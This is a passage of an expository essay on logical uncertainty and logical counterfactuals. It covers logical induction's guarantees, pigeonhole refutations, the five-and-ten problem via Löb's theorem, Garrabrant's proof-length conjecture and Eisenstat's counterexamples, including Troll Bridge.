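- Take any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. The price on day n of "this theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.
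- The same is true of any other consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, even one that is stronger than the reasoner's own.
- Suppose an efficient program prints an inconsistent theory each day. The price on day n of "the theory for day n is inconsistent" tends to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the first two results are unimpressive by themselves. A reasoner could achieve both by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. But that reasoner would trust each inconsistent theory until its refutation appeared, which the third result rules out. Even with these results, a reasoner's own theory can neither prove nor disprove that it is consistent for proofs of every length, so the probability the reasoner assigns to that statement settles strictly between 0 and 1.

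The pigeonhole beliefs are a simple case of the third result. A program can print the list for n holes on day n, since the list has only about n³/2 clauses. Every list is inconsistent, so the probability that the reasoner assigns on day n to "the list for n holes is inconsistent" tends to 1 as n grows.

This is less surprising than it sounds for Peano arithmetic, because the theory has a single proof that covers every n. To see the reasoner learn from examples, suppose the deductive process can only write out resolution refutations and confirms the case of n holes on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,048,576, it has confirmed only 20 cases.

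Whenever the price of that day's case is below 90 cents, a trader can buy one share, then wait for the deductive process to confirm the case before looking for another share below 90 cents. Each purchase earns at least ten cents, and the trader never risks more than 90 cents of its original money. If such shares kept appearing forever, its profit would have no limit. So from some day onwards, the price of each day's case stays at or above 90 cents. The same argument works for 99 cents.

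Once this happens, the reasoner is confident about each new case long before anyone could confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, could begin to trust new ones whose proofs were out of reach. But being confident does not mean the reasoner has a refutation.

### Judging belief sets that follow no pattern

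For the pigeonhole lists, the answer is always the same. A program might instead print a set of random-looking clauses each day, some consistent and some not. Suppose that in the long run 30 per cent of the sets are inconsistent, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of days with a different percentage. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues then implies that the price of "today's set is inconsistent" tends to 0.3. For the same reason, the reasoner gives a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being a 7, provided the digits are similarly hard to predict.

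If the program instead prints larger and larger random sets of 3-clauses, with six clauses per variable, the probability the reasoner assigns to each set being inconsistent should approach 1, because nearly all such sets are inconsistent. The reasoner can then be almost sure that its beliefs contain a contradiction but have no practical way to derive it.

Mathematicians also judge statements before they have proofs. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) examines the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked this up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A failure beyond that would be a great coincidence, and since nobody can see a reason for such a failure, Gowers thinks we should believe the conjecture.

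DeDeo assumes that a statement is true for a good reason only if it has a reasonably short proof. If NP ≠ coNP, a great many true statements have no such proof, and DeDeo cites results showing that no efficient algorithm can identify them. We therefore can't assume that every coincidence has a reason that someone could find. Patterns in the early cases can also mislead. For small n, the number of primes up to n is always below a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

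It would be a coincidence if the random clauses were consistent. If a large set with six clauses per variable turned out to be consistent, we might suspect that someone had chosen an assignment first and picked clauses to fit it. Inconsistency needs no special explanation, so a reasoner can reasonably bet on it without a refutation.

### No deadline and an enormous running time

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say that prices become accurate "in a timely manner", meaning that the price of the nth sentence is nearly right on day n for all large enough n, but they set no limit on how large n has to be. One of their theorems shows that prices that meet the criterion still meet it if we replace every price on day 23 with zero. The same is true if we change the prices on the first billion days, so the criterion implies nothing about the price of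 "the list for 10,000 holes is inconsistent" on day 10,000.

This kind of guarantee also permits any error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. With n holes, the sure loss on each hole is 1/n, so if the number of holes grows each day, a reasoner can keep overpaying for bets on every hole and still satisfy the guarantee.

No program can calculate, for any sentence and any confidence level below 1, a deadline after which the sentence's probability will always exceed that level if the sentence is provable. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while tracking the sentence's probability. If the sentence is provable, the search succeeds. If it isn't, its probability settles below 1 and eventually misses one of the deadlines. But no program can decide provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic.

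The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To keep traders within their budgets, it values their holdings under every truth assignment compatible with the public list, which it finds by trying all possible assignments. If the holdings involved all 110 variables for 11 pigeons and ten holes, there would be about 10³³ assignments to try. The reasoner that learns to anticipate long refutations therefore has to do the kind of exhaustive checking that a limited reasoner is trying to avoid. The algorithm then sets its prices by trying every possible set until one works.

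Garrabrant and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting but impractical, and add that the algorithm has no way to choose which questions to spend time on. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that finish within about n² steps, would reduce the running time, but the prices would then reflect fewer patterns. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as an answer to logical uncertainty and defines it by the same condition, which requires that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit but sets no deadline.

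### When the premises themselves are inconsistent

In the pigeonhole example, the reasoner judges sentences about the lists without accepting any of the lists. Suppose instead that it accepts the 561 beliefs about 11 pigeons, and the deductive process adds them to the public list one a day. After 560 days, some assignments still satisfy everything on the list, but from day 561 on, none do. There is then no assignment under which to value anyone's holdings, so no trader can exploit the market and any prices meet the criterion, even a dollar each for every sentence and its negation.

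This is another form of explosion, and it happens however long the refutation is. The prices lose all their guarantees as soon as the last belief goes on the list, even if nobody could derive the contradiction in the lifetime of the universe.

The reasoner can avoid this by keeping the 561 beliefs off the public list and letting the market price them like any other sentences. If the list contains only truths of logic, the prices eventually settle at coherent probabilities. Each belief's price then settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the 561 settled prices add up to at most 560.

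## Can proof length say what would follow from a false assumption?

People often reason from assumptions that will turn out to be false. Someone choosing between two actions works out what would happen after each, although they will take only one. If the chooser is a program, its code already determines which action it takes. Assuming that it takes the other action contradicts facts about the code, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

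Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational choice avoid the problem by treating an agent as separate from its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) study agents that do have to reason about themselves in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. They call a claim about what would happen if something logically impossible were true a "counterpossible". Some of these claims seem sensible. For example, the claim that much of the Internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP would still seem right after someone had proved that P ≠ NP. But after that proof, logic would equally support the claim that the cryptography would be fine if P equalled NP.

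Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code always chooses Low. We look for its best action by searching for a proof that some action leads to a payoff of 3. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not choose Medium, so it also proves "if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3". Soares and Fallenstein point out that if we consider Medium before High, we will wrongly pick Medium as the best action.

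### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. It knows the rules and its own code, and it chooses by looking for proofs about what each action would pay. Suppose it searches for a proof that "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing." It takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 otherwise.

1. Suppose the claim has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
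2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of the claim is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
4. So if the claim has a proof, it is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, because the argument uses only the rules and the agent's code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it also proves the statement. So the claim has a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

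*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* gives a derivation of this kind line by line. Every step is valid and the claim is true, but it is useless as advice because it is true only because the agent acts on it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and describes an agent that fails because a malicious proof searcher gives it such a proof.

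### Why a limit on proof length does not help

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, measured here in symbols. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* explains why this limit might seem to block the argument from Löb's theorem. Since the agent acts only on proofs it can find, we can show only that the claim is true if it has a short proof, but Löb's theorem requires us to show that the claim is true if it has a proof of any length.

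Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f(k) grows fast enough, Peano arithmetic proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f(k) must grow depends on how many more symbols it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write out the proof itself. Critch expects the length to grow by a constant factor in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

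Let k be the limit on the length of proofs our agent can search for, and let p(k) be its claim about the 5 and the 10. The theorem then applies with f(k) = k, so every agent of this kind with a large enough limit takes the 5. The useless proof is also short, because it consists of one general proof for all large k plus a few lines that fill in the agent's own limit. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, for example, takes 101 digits to write out.

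The same effect can be beneficial. Critch considers two copies of a program, each of which cooperates with the other if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate. For large enough k, both cooperate, even though it looks as though each would wait for the other forever. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked about this gave a correct argument at first.

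### Doing what you have proved you won't do

An agent can block the useless proof by taking any action that it proves it will not take. *A model of UDT without proof limits* builds this rule into an agent with three steps.

1. Search for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this much", until there is one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L symbols for one that says "I do not take this action". If there is one, take that action.
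3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Suppose this agent finds a proof that taking the 10 pays nothing. Step 2 allows proofs long enough to include the proof, directly from the rules, that taking the 10 pays 10. Together, the two proofs show that the agent does not take the 10, so the agent takes it. Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false, which cannot happen. So the agent never finds such a proof in step 1, and it takes the 10.

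Peano arithmetic can still prove that this agent does not take the 5, by working through everything the agent does. But the rule makes any such proof at least 10^L symbols long, because the agent would have found a shorter one in step 2 and taken the 5. The rule could still fail if a useless proof were exponentially shorter than the ordinary one. Also, searching proofs of up to 10^L symbols is far beyond any real machine, even when L is 100.

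### Garrabrant's conjecture

The rule works by making refutations long, so proof length alone might identify the sensible consequences of a false assumption. Scott Garrabrant proposed this in May 2015 at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "A implies B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "A implies not B", then B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A.

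A proof of "A implies B" and a proof of "A implies not B" together refute A, as in the step-budget lemma. So if A has only long refutations and "A implies B" has a short proof, every proof of "A implies not B" must be long. In practice, under the conjecture, we would trust whatever has a short proof from an assumption that is hard to refute.

Garrabrant deliberately left "legitimate counterfactual consequence", "much shorter" and "length of the shortest proof" undefined, and relied on examples to explain the first. "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "there is a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether 3-clause sets are consistent", and "P ≠ NP" is not, regardless of which is true. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so a consequence could be legitimate without meeting it. Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong, but after many failed attempts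 to find a counterexample they nicknamed it "the Trolljecture".

### The counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form. An agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives it 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise, while action 2 gives it 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

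Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield nothing. The proof, slightly shortened, is as follows.

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
2. Given that proof, one can check from the code that the agent takes action 1. So Peano arithmetic also proves "the agent takes action 1".
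3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent gets 10. This happens only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. Action 1 therefore pays nothing.

There is no proof that the agent would get something if it took action 1. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get nothing. A proof that the agent would get something would therefore also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. But there is a short proof that the agent would get nothing. So according to the conjecture, if the agent took action 1, it would get nothing and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

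The mistake is in step 1, which goes backwards from the action to the search that caused it. The inference is valid, but it is not how we work out what an action would cause. A low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one. In the standard theory of causation, we imagine an intervention by cutting the links between an event and its causes, then following only its effects. A proof can go in either direction, and the backward route can be shorter.

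The counterexample still works when the rival proof exists but is longer. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to some length limit. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the agent does not take action 1, by running through the whole failed search, and "if it takes action 1, it gets 10" follows. That proof must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 gets the agent nothing stays short as the limit increases. So we can make the gap between the two proofs' lengths as large as we like, and the shorter proof still gives the wrong payoff.

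A bounded version of Gödel's theorem shows when the problem disappears. If a theory can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of up to a somewhat larger length, then it has a contradiction of about that length. Suppose action 1 gives the agent 10 unless Peano arithmetic has a contradiction of at most M symbols. If the agent's limit is far below M, the argument above still works, using the bounded theorem in step 4. If the limit is far enough above M, the agent can prove no such contradiction exists, because the length of such a proof is polynomial in M. It then takes action 1 and gets 10.

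### A weaker version and a second counterexample

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by adding the facts we want to keep, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, to the false assumption. It then gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1:

value = (length of shortest disproof) ÷ (length of shortest disproof + length of shortest proof)

If the shortest proof has 100 symbols and the shortest disproof has 900, the value is 0.9. The revised conjecture is that the correct consequences of taking an action are those with high values. In Eisenstat's example, the assumptions are now that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. "The agent gets 10" follows directly from the rules. "The agent gets nothing" also follows, since the assumptions are inconsistent, but the known proof is longer because it includes a proof of Gödel's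 theorem. The value of "gets 10" should therefore be close to 1.

This depends on which axioms the reasoner starts with. The inconsistency is much easier to find if they already include Gödel's theorem, as they would for a mathematician who had learned it. The values are also of little help if the assumptions have a short refutation, yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly from the axioms of early set theory for years before anyone noticed Russell's short contradiction.

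Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger form of the revised conjecture, which assumes that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. Let X be a statement with no short proof or disproof, such as "this large random set of clauses is consistent".

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 0 |
| Action b | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action a if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. No such proof exists, so it takes b. But suppose it takes a. Then its search found a proof in Peano arithmetic that a yields 10, and everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, so a yields 10. This argument takes only a few lines even if X is false, in which case a would really yield nothing. Proving that a yields nothing would require disproving X, which by assumption takes a long time.

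One person replied to Eisenstat that 10 is the right answer, because if the agent took action a, there would have to be a short proof of X. They conceded that this repeats the backward reasoning of the first counterexample, but argued that some such reasoning is needed to predict other programs that run related code. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* says in an update that its own version fails too. Proof length still gives the right answer in simple problems like the five-and-ten, where the payoffs follow directly from the rules and do not depend on what the agent can prove.

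### Imagining that the pigeons fit

Suppose a reasoner limited to resolution is asked to imagine that 10,001 pigeons each have one of 10,000 holes to themselves. The shortest refutation has more than 10¹⁴³ lines, so the reasoner can explore this assumption for any practical length of time without reaching a contradiction. The agent with a limited search in Eisenstat's first example is just as safe from contradiction, yet the conclusion about its payoff that has a short proof is still wrong. When the shortest refutation is long, two conflicting conclusions can't both have short proofs, but the one that does may still be wrong about the imagined situation.

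It is unclear how to describe a case in which all the pigeons fit. Perhaps 10,001 would equal 10,000, or perhaps some law of logic would fail. The clauses do not settle this, and we can learn little from proof length about where any pigeon would be. Let L be the length of the shortest refutation in lines. If we allow weakening, both "pigeon 1 is in hole 1" and its negation have proofs of about L lines, since each follows from a contradiction. The renaming arguments in the section on step budgets show that a proof of the statement needs at least about L/2 lines, and a proof of its negation at least about L/10,000. So the value of "pigeon 1 is in hole 1" could be anywhere between about 1/10,001 and 2/3.

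### Later attempts

*Counterfactual Induction* tries to combine values based on proof length with logical induction, the market in sentences described in the previous section. It finds that these values need not behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every statement that narrows it down to one, two or three of them has value 1/2. The four statements that narrow it down to three events have a total value of 2. Under any probability distribution, their probabilities add up to 3, because each event appears in three of them. If the market's prices came from a probability distribution, a trader could always profit from this difference. The proposal therefore allows prices that need not add up as probabilities do.

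Eisenstat's first example is now better known as *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the formal version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent can easily get this right if it uses a separate account of what its actions cause instead of relying on what they logically imply, but someone has to supply that account.

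One approach is to put logical facts in an order, so that changing one affects only those that come later. In comments on *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat is pessimistic about finding such an order. It seems absurd, for example, that there is a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Ordering facts by how easy they are to prove is vulnerable to the second counterexample, because hard statements that could serve as X are easy to produce. An order that is easy to define puts the agent's decision first and lets everything else depend on it. Eisenstat notes that this works wherever choosing by proof search works. But it fails on the first counterexample, because it treats everything that provably follows from the decision as an effect of it.
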